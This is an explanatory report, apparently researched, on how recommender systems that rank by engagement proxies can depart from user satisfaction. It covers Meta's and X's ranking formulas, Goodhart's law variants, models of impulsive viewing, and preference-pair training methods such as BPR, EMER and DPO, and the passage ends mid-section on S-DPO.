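# Goodhart's law in recommender systems: how ranking by a proxy departs from what users want

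## How recommenders rank, and what Goodhart's law says

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person, from far more than anyone could look through, and puts them in order. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, music services use them to build playlists, and Facebook, Instagram and X use them to choose much of what appears in the feed.

The companies that run recommender systems generally want their users to be satisfied, meaning that users themselves judge an item or a session to have been worth having. Few users ever tell them this, but platforms have huge amounts of data on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. So engineers train models to predict engagement, and the feed sorts posts by the predictions. Satisfaction is the target, and engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity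 that the system optimises in the target's place. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to its target once somebody starts optimising it.

### From opening the app to seeing a post

Two companies have published fairly detailed accounts of their ranking. Meta (2023) described Explore, Instagram's section for discovering new things, and X (2026), formerly Twitter, documented the code behind its main feed, "For You". The systems differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

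For each request, a recommender first searches for candidate posts. Instagram holds billions of posts, too many to score each time, so methods that take little compute narrow them to a few thousand. One common method gives every user and every post an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts these lists in training until a user's numbers are close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with. X collects recent posts from the accounts a person follows and uses this kind of search to add posts from strangers. It also removes duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked authors. Because the search selects for likely engagement, a post that someone would have valued may never be scored if it looks unlike anything they have clicked or liked.

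A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it, hide it and so on. Each estimate is a predicted-behaviour score. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the fuller code that X released that August, counts about sixty predictions. Meta's main network needs too much computation to run on thousands of posts, so a lighter one first picks the top hundred. Engineers train the lighter network to predict which posts the main one would rank highest, so its ranking is already a proxy for another model's.

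Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of the company's short-video feed, lists ten significant predictions that its models make. Six are about whether the user will watch, for how long, and whether they will continue to the next video. The other four are about whether the user will open a video in full screen, like it, hide it, or ask to see less of its kind. Meta says the resulting ranking puts videos of more "value" to the user higher up, but none of the ten predictions is about whether the user will be glad to have watched.

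A value formula then turns the predictions into a single number for each item. Meta's engineers call theirs a value model, and it has this form:

score = w_click · P(click) + w_like · P(like) − w_see less · P(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight the engineers choose. X's formula is the same kind of weighted sum, with negative weights on actions such as blocking or reporting.

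The feed sorts by this number, with some adjustments. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75%. Occasionally, a post by a little-known author is moved up to around fifteenth place. The system selects fifty posts but shows thirty-five, because a check for spam and rule-breaking after the ranking removes some. Meta also filters or demotes potentially harmful posts at this stage, and may break up runs of posts by one author.

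As the user scrolls, the platform logs what they do. These logs are implicit feedback, which is behaviour treated as a sign of preference, as opposed to a rating or a survey answer. The platform uses them to train its models again, and Meta can retrain its Explore models every hour. But people can only react to what they saw, so the logs hold no direct evidence about posts that the last version of the model ranked too low to appear.

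### What the weights do

Suppose a platform scores short videos by the formula

score = P(like) + 5 · P(comment) + 0.02 · (expected seconds of watching)

and two clips are competing for the top place in one person's feed, a recipe and a disputed penalty kick.

| Clip | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score with comment weight 5 | Score with comment weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
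| Penalty kick | 0.05 | 0.12 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.69 |

With a weight of 5 on comments, the penalty kick comes first, and more than half of its score (0.60 of 1.05) comes from the predicted chance that this person will comment. With a weight of 2, the recipe comes first. The order flips at a weight of about 4.1. The user and the predictions are the same in the last two columns, and only the weight, a number in a settings file, has changed. Neither column shows which clip the person would have been happier to see.

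Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian technology press, lists the weights in X's August release as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not the number of people who already have. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to explain the mistake. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If a viewer's chance of reporting a post is exactly a thousandth of their chance of liking it, the report term subtracts a little under half of what the like term adds.

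So a weight both corrects for how rare an action is and reflects how much somebody thinks the action matters. An outsider cannot tell from the number alone how much each factor contributes.

The weights also change. In 2023, when Twitter first published its formula, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed a former Facebook data scientist's reading that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 under the August 2026 weights, though the underlying models have changed too, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Platforms adjust these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at the time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code,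 reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, in four steps, while the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. These comparisons assume that X runs the code it publishes, which nobody outside the company can confirm, as several readers pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, a 2023 post, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Meta combines many predictions, including some that draw on surveys, because no single one perfectly gauges whether a post is valuable to someone. Combining them helps when their errors differ. If predicted likes overestimate a post's value and predicted shares underestimate it, the errors partly cancel. It works less well when the errors point the same way. A video that people cannot stop watching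 but later regret starting will score well on watch time, on completion and on the chance of moving to the next video.

### How a team decides that a ranking is better

Most platforms would choose between a comment weight of 5 and one of 2 with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the live system and compares the groups after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the weight. The team still has to decide what to compare. If it counts minutes watched, the version with more minutes wins. Many teams also look at retention, which is whether users come back, or on how many days.

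A/B tests are slow, so engineers usually try a new model on old logs first. They often score it with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit the nearer the relevant items are to the top. In its simplest form, a relevant item in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach. If there is only one relevant item, a model scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. In a recommender's logs, "relevant" normally means that the user clicked the item or acted on it in some other way, so a high NDCG shows that the model places what people engaged with near the top.

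Engineers use both measures to adjust the formula. Meta says that Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, including the weights. One way it tunes them is to choose a goal metric, limit how far certain other metrics may fall, and run an automatic search that tries settings on live users, which sometimes takes more than a month. Another is to learn from past experiments how changes in offline metrics translate into changes in online ones, and then search offline. That takes hours, but Meta notes that it needs a strong correlation between the two kinds of metric. With either method, optimisation happens at two levels, because engineers pick the scoring rule that gives the best metrics and the feed then uses that rule to pick the posts with the highest scores.

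### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he remarked that a regularity found in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version most people know came later, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it into circulation in a 1997 paper on British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The "target" in that sentence is what this subject calls the proxy. The wording is unlucky, but it has stuck.)

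The regularity in Goodhart's law can collapse for more than one reason, which the law itself does not explain. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types. In the regressional type, selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). In the extremal type, selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relation to the target no longer holds. For example, the relation between viewing time and what users want may hold at ten minutes a day but not at five hours. In the causal type, whoever is optimising intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between proxy and target, for example by starting videos automatically, which raises the number of videos played without users having chosen them. In the adversarial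 type, other people exploit the proxy for their own goals, as when creators fish for replies because replies count towards ranking.

The types often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate model helps with the regressional type but may do little about creators who study the weights. For them, X seems to have tried labels. According to Mick, X introduced these in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and according to its notes, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of such posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in effect, because one switch is missing from the public code.

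El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the target, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and target occur. Machine-learning researchers use "over-optimisation" or "reward hacking" for the general problem, in which further training raises the proxy while the target stalls or falls. Engineers who keep raising a recommender's score waste their time under the weak form, and under the strong form they leave users worse off than if they had stopped earlier.

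### A chain of proxies

Engagement is only one of the things that stand in for satisfaction. Between what a user thinks of a feed and the number that finally sorts it, there can be as many as five substitutions:

1. Satisfaction, the user's own judgement.
2. A survey answer, if the platform asks for one and the user replies.
3. Behaviour, which the platform can log for everybody, including all the people who never answer surveys.
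4. Predicted behaviour, a model's estimate of what the user would do with an item they have not yet seen.
5. A constructed preference pair, which is a training example stating that one item should rank above another for a given user. The user never stated this; a rule or a model derives it from behaviour or from predictions of behaviour.
6. The model score, the number that a model trained on such pairs gives to each item.

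Few systems use all six. X's published formula computes a final score directly from predicted behaviour, with no pairs in between, and Meta mixes predictions based on surveys with predictions based on behaviour. The gaps between neighbouring items on the list are largely independent of one another. Much of the engineering effort goes into better models and more data, which can bring predicted behaviour very close to actual behaviour but don't narrow the gap between behaviour and satisfaction.

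## Engagement, preference and satisfaction

Measuring the gap between behaviour and satisfaction requires a definition of what it means for users to get what they want. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least four definitions.

Revealed preference is what people choose. In the simplest definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on preferences, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they pick X from a set of options that also contains Y. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

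Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in people's choices. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he shows no preference when he chooses a toaster, although one of them hurts him.

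The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the encyclopedia, defines a considered preference as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. People also have preferences about their preferences, as when someone likes a programme but wishes they didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls these meta-preferences.

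All four can differ for a single evening. Suppose a nurse opens a video app in bed at 11 p.m. and watches for 100 minutes. She spends 60 minutes on dashcam footage of drivers shouting at each other, 30 on stand-up comedy and 10 on Italian lessons. When the app once asked about her interests, she ticked "languages". If asked every minute how she felt, she would have reported irritation during the dashcam clips, boredom during the Italian and pleasure during the comedy. On her next day off, she thinks she should have watched one comedian and gone to sleep.

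| Notion of what she wants | Evidence for it | What the feed should have done at 11.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Where her minutes went | Show dashcam clips |
| Stated preference | The box she ticked | Show Italian lessons |
| Experienced utility | Her mood, minute by minute | Show comedy |
| Considered preference | Her view once rested | Help her to stop |

Only her viewing reaches the platform without anybody having to ask.

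### The argument for engagement

The case for treating engagement as a measure of value runs like this:

1. People choose what they value.
2. The feed offers them a real choice.
3. The log records that choice.
4. So more engagement means more value.

The economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that a person's actual choices demonstrate what they prefer. There are also good practical reasons to start from behaviour. It is harder to fake than a stated preference, since an hour of watching takes an hour and ticking "languages" takes a second. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger at every meal. Behavioural data is also plentiful, and it isn't influenced by how an interviewer words a question.

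Asking users what they want also has problems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that people may misreport what they want in order to get better recommendations. Creators likewise have an incentive to insist that their posts are relevant to everybody. Most people also won't make the effort to specify what they want. According to *Compass* (2026), only a small fraction of users build a custom feed on the platforms that allow it. Defenders of engagement can also fairly point out that almost everyone would choose Netflix's recommendations over a random selection from its catalogue.

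So behaviour is clearly evidence of something. The argument needs more than that, though, and each of its premises runs into trouble.

Whether people choose what they value depends on what "value" means. Some economists treat preferences only as patterns in choices and leave mental states to psychologists. By that definition, people always choose what they value, but saying that users value what they engage with then means only that they engage with it. To show that its users are better off, a platform needs a definition of "value" that allows people to choose things they don't value. Whether people choose what they value then becomes a question that evidence can help answer.

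Some of that evidence comes from a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, which *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites. Milkman and colleagues compared the order in which customers rented films with the order in which they returned them. The films people queued differed from those they got round to watching. One of the 2024 paper's authors had the same experience with their first Netflix DVD, *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. They returned it unwatched after four months.

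Anwar and colleagues model this by giving each item two qualities for a given user: enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on enrichment. Say a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, and a dashcam clip has enrichment 2 and temptation 7. With λ = 0.3, the documentary scores 3.8 and the clip 5.5, so the user watches the clip. The model's authors assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. With λ = 0.6, the documentary scores 5.6 and the clip 4.0, so the same person would choose one and give the higher rating to the other.

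Training on logs may make this worse. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so a model trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly from the quick reactions. Her paper offers a framework but no new measurements, so the size of the effect remains an open question.

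What people watch in a feed is weak evidence of what they want, because a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person had. In a scrolling feed, the user chooses between the current clip, a next one they haven't seen, and putting the phone down. If a nurse watches dashcam clips in her feed, that doesn't show that she prefers them to a documentary the system ranked four-hundredth. Viewing also depends on what else a person could be doing. One person who owned *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD but had never watched it finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, and anyone reading the airline's log would have taken that person for a keen viewer.

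Staying on a platform also does not show that people approve of how it ranks content. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined users. Their comments suggested that ranking by engagement persists because it suits platforms' incentives, not because it reflects what users value.

A viewing log records what people did but not why they did it. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person can finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons. Trattner gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The feed may keep showing material about the illness even after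 the results turn out to be reassuring. If someone falls asleep with autoplay on, the log can also include twenty minutes of viewing they never chose.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a choice shows which item someone picked, not how much it was worth to them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) demonstrate this with a model whose users have no self-control problems. On each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user takes whichever is better for them, or does something else if that is better still. Popular items have a modest value for everybody, set at 1 in the main comparison. Niche items have a high value for a few fans and a negative value for everyone else.

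If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by recommending only popular items. A user who sees two popular items already picks one on 84% of visits, so a fan's engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points. A fan's utility has no such limit. If one user in ten is a fan, formulas from Besbes and colleagues give a fan an average utility of about 9 per visit when a niche item is offered, against 1.9 when it isn't. They compare the all-popular policy with one that tries niche items on new users and drops them for those who don't respond. When the next visit counts for 99% as much as the current one, trying niche items lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%.

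### A model of impulsive and reflective users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, bring self-control problems back into the analysis. They assume a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. The platform is like a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could simply refill it.

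In the model, a user watches items one at a time and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item until it loses interest. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, called the span of the content. Watching an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self cares only about the next item. With probability p, called the "moreishness" of the content, it continues to the next item without letting the reflective self decide.

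A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

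The reflective self can foresee all this, so the user doesn't open the app if the utility would be negative. The platform can measure session length but not utility, and moreishness lengthens sessions while lowering utility.

With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Average session (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
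| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

An A/B test of either change, longer-lasting interest or the jump in moreishness to 0.75, would show sessions growing from 5 items to 8. A team would probably adopt both, though longer-lasting interest raises utility to 8 and the jump in moreishness cuts it to 2.

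The last two rows show what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits. They prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility, no better off than if they had never opened the app.

Some moreishness can be good for users, because gripping items may also be better ones. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, p, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where sessions average 13.6 items and utility has fallen to zero. This is an example of the extremal type of Goodhart's law. Longer sessions mean higher utility only up to a point, and a platform that measures only session length can't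 tell where that point is.

The paper also proves that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span with less value per item. The second case requires no weakness of will. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done.

On the other hand, engagement is a good guide if nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and average values all lie within β of some v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

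2β · (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and sessions of five items, the loss is at most about 1.1, out of a utility of around 5. Nearly all of this loss comes from the differences in value, which count again with every item watched. A feed that mixes news, jokes and lessons may well fail that condition even if none of its content is addictive.

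### What could tell the cases apart

Session length can't show whether content is moreish or has lasting interest, but other evidence might. The most direct test is to survey users after their sessions and see whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores.

A platform could also check whether people are happier after long sessions than after short ones. In the model, utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. But comparing sessions within one version of a feed can't replace comparing versions. In the table's row with p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, people who stay longer get more out of their sessions, even though the rise in moreishness cut average utility from 5 to 2.

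Asking people how long they had meant to stay measures moreishness more closely. In that same row, users want to watch five items but watch eight. The number of unwanted items, three, equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.75. Regretted time is a poor goal in itself, though, because it is also zero for a user who has quit altogether.

A team can find some signs of moreish content without a survey. If users differ in what else they could be doing, very moreish content produces longer sessions from fewer people, so a team should count visits as well as minutes. Prompts to take a break also help, because someone who is still interested will carry on, whereas someone who was watching on impulse may leave. And if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The authors caution that these inferences depend on the designer's intuition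 about what a feature does to users, which the data alone can't supply.

Using visit counts to measure what users want also depends on the optimistic assumption that users correctly foresee how a session will go. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness would keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and retention would look healthy. The model leaves out habit formation, though the paper mentions evidence that habits may play a major role in overconsumption. The model also stipulates that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

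### Whether satisfaction is a better target

One objection to that stipulation is that people's judgements may be no more reliable than their choices, because people adapt to their circumstances, misremember and give answers they think others will approve of.

There is strong evidence that people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched sixteen short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation), and moved a knob to report how they felt as they watched. Each clip came in versions of about 45 and 120 seconds. People's overall ratings afterwards correlated with the average of the most intense moment and the end, at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers took that average into account, length made almost no difference. In a trial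 with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The added minute was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before, and those given the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad. By the same logic, users might rate a dull hour on a feed more highly if it ended with a good joke.

People are also poor at predicting how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, attribute this partly to people's failure to foresee how much they will adapt to new circumstances, and partly to the "focusing illusion", the tendency to overestimate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. These errors count against relying on what users say they will want, such as the nurse's tick beside "languages".

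Philosophers also disagree about what makes a person's life go well. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory. On the first, a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. The second kind is based on mental states such as happiness, and the third on a list of goods such as health and friendship that count whether or not the person wants them. Recommender research mostly assumes that satisfying preferences is what matters. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that it does so without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

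Some of these objections apply to the survey and others to satisfaction itself. When people give a socially approved answer, the fault is in the survey, since their real judgement may be different. Misremembering counts against satisfaction only if the true target is pleasure at the time, and many people would say a hard film was worth watching although they didn't enjoy every minute. Considered preference avoids many of these errors by definition, but nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal deliberation.

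The target in this report is still satisfaction, as the user judges it looking back. It is what the nurse actually thinks after some reflection, a rough but observable approximation of considered preference. Satisfaction can fall while engagement rises, so researchers can test whether the two diverge. It also lets the user judge, rather than an engineer or a philosopher. Adaptation remains a problem because someone who has grown used to a poor feed may sincerely think it worth their time, and would count as satisfied by this definition.

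## How preference rankings are built from behaviour

A model that sorts a feed has to learn from examples of good orderings, but users almost never provide any. Engineers therefore produce the orderings by applying a rule or a model to what users did. The result is a constructed preference ranking, usually in the form of preference pairs.

### The ideal label and the available ones

Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, define two kinds of label for a pair of videos, i and j. They work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Let s_i be how satisfied the user would truly be with video i, and let e_i(k) be that video's score on behaviour k, for example the predicted chance of a like. Then

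ideal label = 1 if s_i > s_j, otherwise 0

available label for behaviour k = 1 if e_i(k) > e_j(k), otherwise 0

Nobody can observe s, so no platform can compute the ideal label. The available labels are easy to collect, but each pair has one for every behaviour that a platform could predict, and these labels often conflict.

Suppose a commuter watches four minutes of a ten-minute documentary about a shipwreck and does nothing else. She then watches all of a 30-second video of two neighbours quarrelling over a hedge, likes it and leaves a comment.

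| Signal | Documentary | Quarrel | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 240 | 30 | Documentary |
| Share of the video watched | 40% | 100% | Quarrel |
| Actions taken | 0 | 2 | Quarrel |

Her answers to a survey that evening could agree with any of these signals. She may have been gripped by the documentary and stopped only because her bus arrived, in which case seconds watched gives the right order. She may instead have been waiting for the documentary to get interesting, then laughed throughout the quarrel. Or her comment may have been angry, and she may think neither video was worth her time.

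Many systems train on several available labels at once with equal weight, which has the same effect as training on their average. If 1 means "documentary first", the average label here is 1/3. Let P be the model's estimate of the probability that the documentary belongs first. Shao and colleagues show that the loss on the available labels then differs from the loss on the ideal label by

|log((1 − P)/P)| · |ideal label − average available label|

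The first factor grows as the model becomes more confident in either order. The second is 2/3 if the commuter preferred the documentary and 1/3 if she preferred the quarrel. When the signals split evenly, it is 1/2 whatever she thought. When they all agree, it is either 0 or 1, so the labels are most wrong on pairs where every signal points the same wrong way. Behavioural data alone can't separate those pairs from the ones that every signal gets right. (The correction that Shao and colleagues propose gives extra weight to pairs on which the scores conflict.)

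### An item with a record beats an item without one

*BPR* (Bayesian personalised ranking; Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) uses about the simplest rule possible. If a user has viewed, clicked or bought item i, and the log has no record of that user with item j, the method assumes that the user prefers i to j. It doesn't pair two items the user has viewed, or two they haven't. So it doesn't compare the documentary with the quarrel, but it ranks both above everything the commuter has never opened. Someone who has watched 50 videos on a platform with a million of them produces about 50 million pairs, and training picks from these at random.

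The model gives each item a score x for each user. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one pair

−log σ(x_i − x_j)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. BPR treats this number as the probability that the user prefers i. If item i scores one point higher than item j, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises item i's score relative to item j's, with a stronger adjustment when the order is wrong. The full version adds a small penalty for extreme parameter values.

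The method BPR was meant to replace trained a model to predict 1 for every item a user had viewed and 0 for every other item. Rendle and colleagues point out that a model flexible enough to do this perfectly would predict 0 for every unviewed item, and those are the items a recommender has to rank. BPR trains on pairs of items but never pairs two unviewed ones, so the model can still learn to rank one unviewed item above another. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) credits BPR with the first loss designed for ranking from this kind of data.

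The weak assumption is that users like items with no recorded interaction less than items with one. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved items include both items that don't interest the user and items the user may well want to buy or watch later, but the loss treats them all the same way.

### Counting actions and comparing predictions at Kuaishou

BPR can't rank two videos that someone has watched, and on a short-video platform people watch nearly everything for at least a few seconds. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou deals with this. Kuaishou had used a value formula that multiplied predicted-behaviour scores together and had settings that engineers adjusted by hand. It replaced the formula with EMER, a neural network that takes in all of the roughly 500 candidates for a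 request and scores them relative to one another. EMER learns from two kinds of preference pair.

One kind of preference ranking comes from what users did with videos they saw. A video on which the user took several positive actions, such as liking and sharing it, ranks above a video with one positive action, which ranks above a video with none or one the user explicitly disliked. The loss has the same form as in BPR, −log σ(y_i − y_j), where y is the score EMER gives. Under this rule the quarrel ranks above the documentary because it received two positive actions and the documentary received none. He et al. also include watch time in the feedback, but the quarrel would still rank higher if four minutes of viewing counted as one positive action. The rule assumes that satisfaction rises with the number of positive actions, so if a user likes and shares a joke, then follows the maker of a video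 that taught her something, the joke ranks higher.

These pairs are scarce, because most viewers take no action on most videos and nobody can act on a candidate that never appeared. So EMER also builds pairs from predictions. For every predicted-behaviour score k, it compares every two candidates and adds the loss

−[y_k · log σ(y_i − y_j) + (1 − y_k) · log(1 − σ(y_i − y_j))]

where y_k is the available label for score k. Five hundred candidates make 124,750 pairs. With the eight scores that He and colleagues evaluate, that comes to almost a million labels for a single request, whereas ten videos that the user actually watched give at most 45 pairs.

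The labels from different scores contradict one another, so each score's loss needs a weight. EMER sets each weight automatically by dividing the previous version's ranking performance on that score by the current version's. If the current version is worse at placing likeable videos near the top, the weight on predicted likes goes up.

Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), who work on Kuaishou's live-stream shopping, explain in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* that such machinery is necessary because no gold-standard label exists across several objectives. Some methods merge the behaviours into one label before training, so somebody has to decide how many likes equal a share. Others keep the labels separate and merge the losses, as EMER does with its predictions, so the trade-off depends on the weights. Xia and colleagues' own system is designed to find what most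 of the objectives have in common. In the commuter's case, a majority of the three signals would favour the quarrel.

He and colleagues assume that each predicted behaviour reflects a different aspect of satisfaction, so ranking better on all of them must make users more satisfied. This fails for any behaviour that people also engage in when they are unhappy, such as commenting in anger. The researchers also argue that predictions avoid the bias towards videos people have already seen, because every candidate has a prediction. This is only partly right, since the models learned from logs of videos that people saw, and their estimates are likely to be least reliable for the kinds of video the platform rarely shows.

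He and colleagues tested how much each kind of pair contributed by running EMER without one or the other. Compared with the old formula, full EMER raised time spent in the app by 1.39% and likes by 0.44%. Without the pairs from actual behaviour, time spent rose by 1.05% and likes fell by 0.54%. Without the pairs from predictions, time spent rose by 0.94% and likes fell by 1.69%. So the system depends more on predicted behaviour than on actual behaviour.

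In the same test, EMER raised seven-day lifetime, a measure of retention, by 0.196%. In a second part of the app, time spent rose by 1.20% and seven-day lifetime by 0.133%, while likes fell by 0.27%. These are large gains for a mature platform, and He and colleagues list them under "user satisfaction metrics". But neither time spent nor seven-day lifetime measures satisfaction, since content can keep people watching and coming back without satisfying them. The offline evaluation doesn't measure satisfaction either, because it checks how closely EMER's order agrees with the same predicted-behaviour scores that supplied its labels. Kuaishou's engineers have since tried adding pairs made from questionnaires.

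### Direct preference optimisation, without the people

Some researchers use a language model as the recommender. The prompt lists the films or books a user has already chosen, and the model writes the title of the next one. To teach the model to rank, they have borrowed direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for making language models' answers fit people's preferences.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with pairs of answers to the same prompt. A human labeller has seen both answers and marked the better one. The loss for one pair is

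−log σ( β · log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

The preferred answer is w and the other is l. π(w) is the probability that the model being trained writes w in response to the prompt, and π_ref(w) is the same probability for a frozen reference model, normally a copy made before this training began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. β is a positive number that controls how close the model stays to the reference.

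Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the other answer 4%, and after some training the model gives them 3% and 2%. The fractions are now 1.5 and 0.5. With β = 1, σ gives 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. With β = 0.1, the same changes reduce the loss only to 0.64, so training keeps pushing the model further from where it started.

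The formula comes from an older, two-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first step trains a separate reward model to predict which answers labellers prefer. The second trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that in the ideal solution to the second step, the reward for an answer equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the separate reward model.

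Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* that this is close to BPR. If the reference model encodes nothing about recommendation and gives every title about the same probability, then β · log(π/π_ref) is a score for the item, and the DPO loss is BPR's loss applied to that score. DPO's original data was better than a click log because it came from people who had seen both answers. Recommendation researchers used the same loss without data from such people.

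In their version, S-DPO, the preferred answer is the title that came next in the user's log, and the rejected answers are several titles drawn at random. If r stands for β · log(π/π_ref), the loss is

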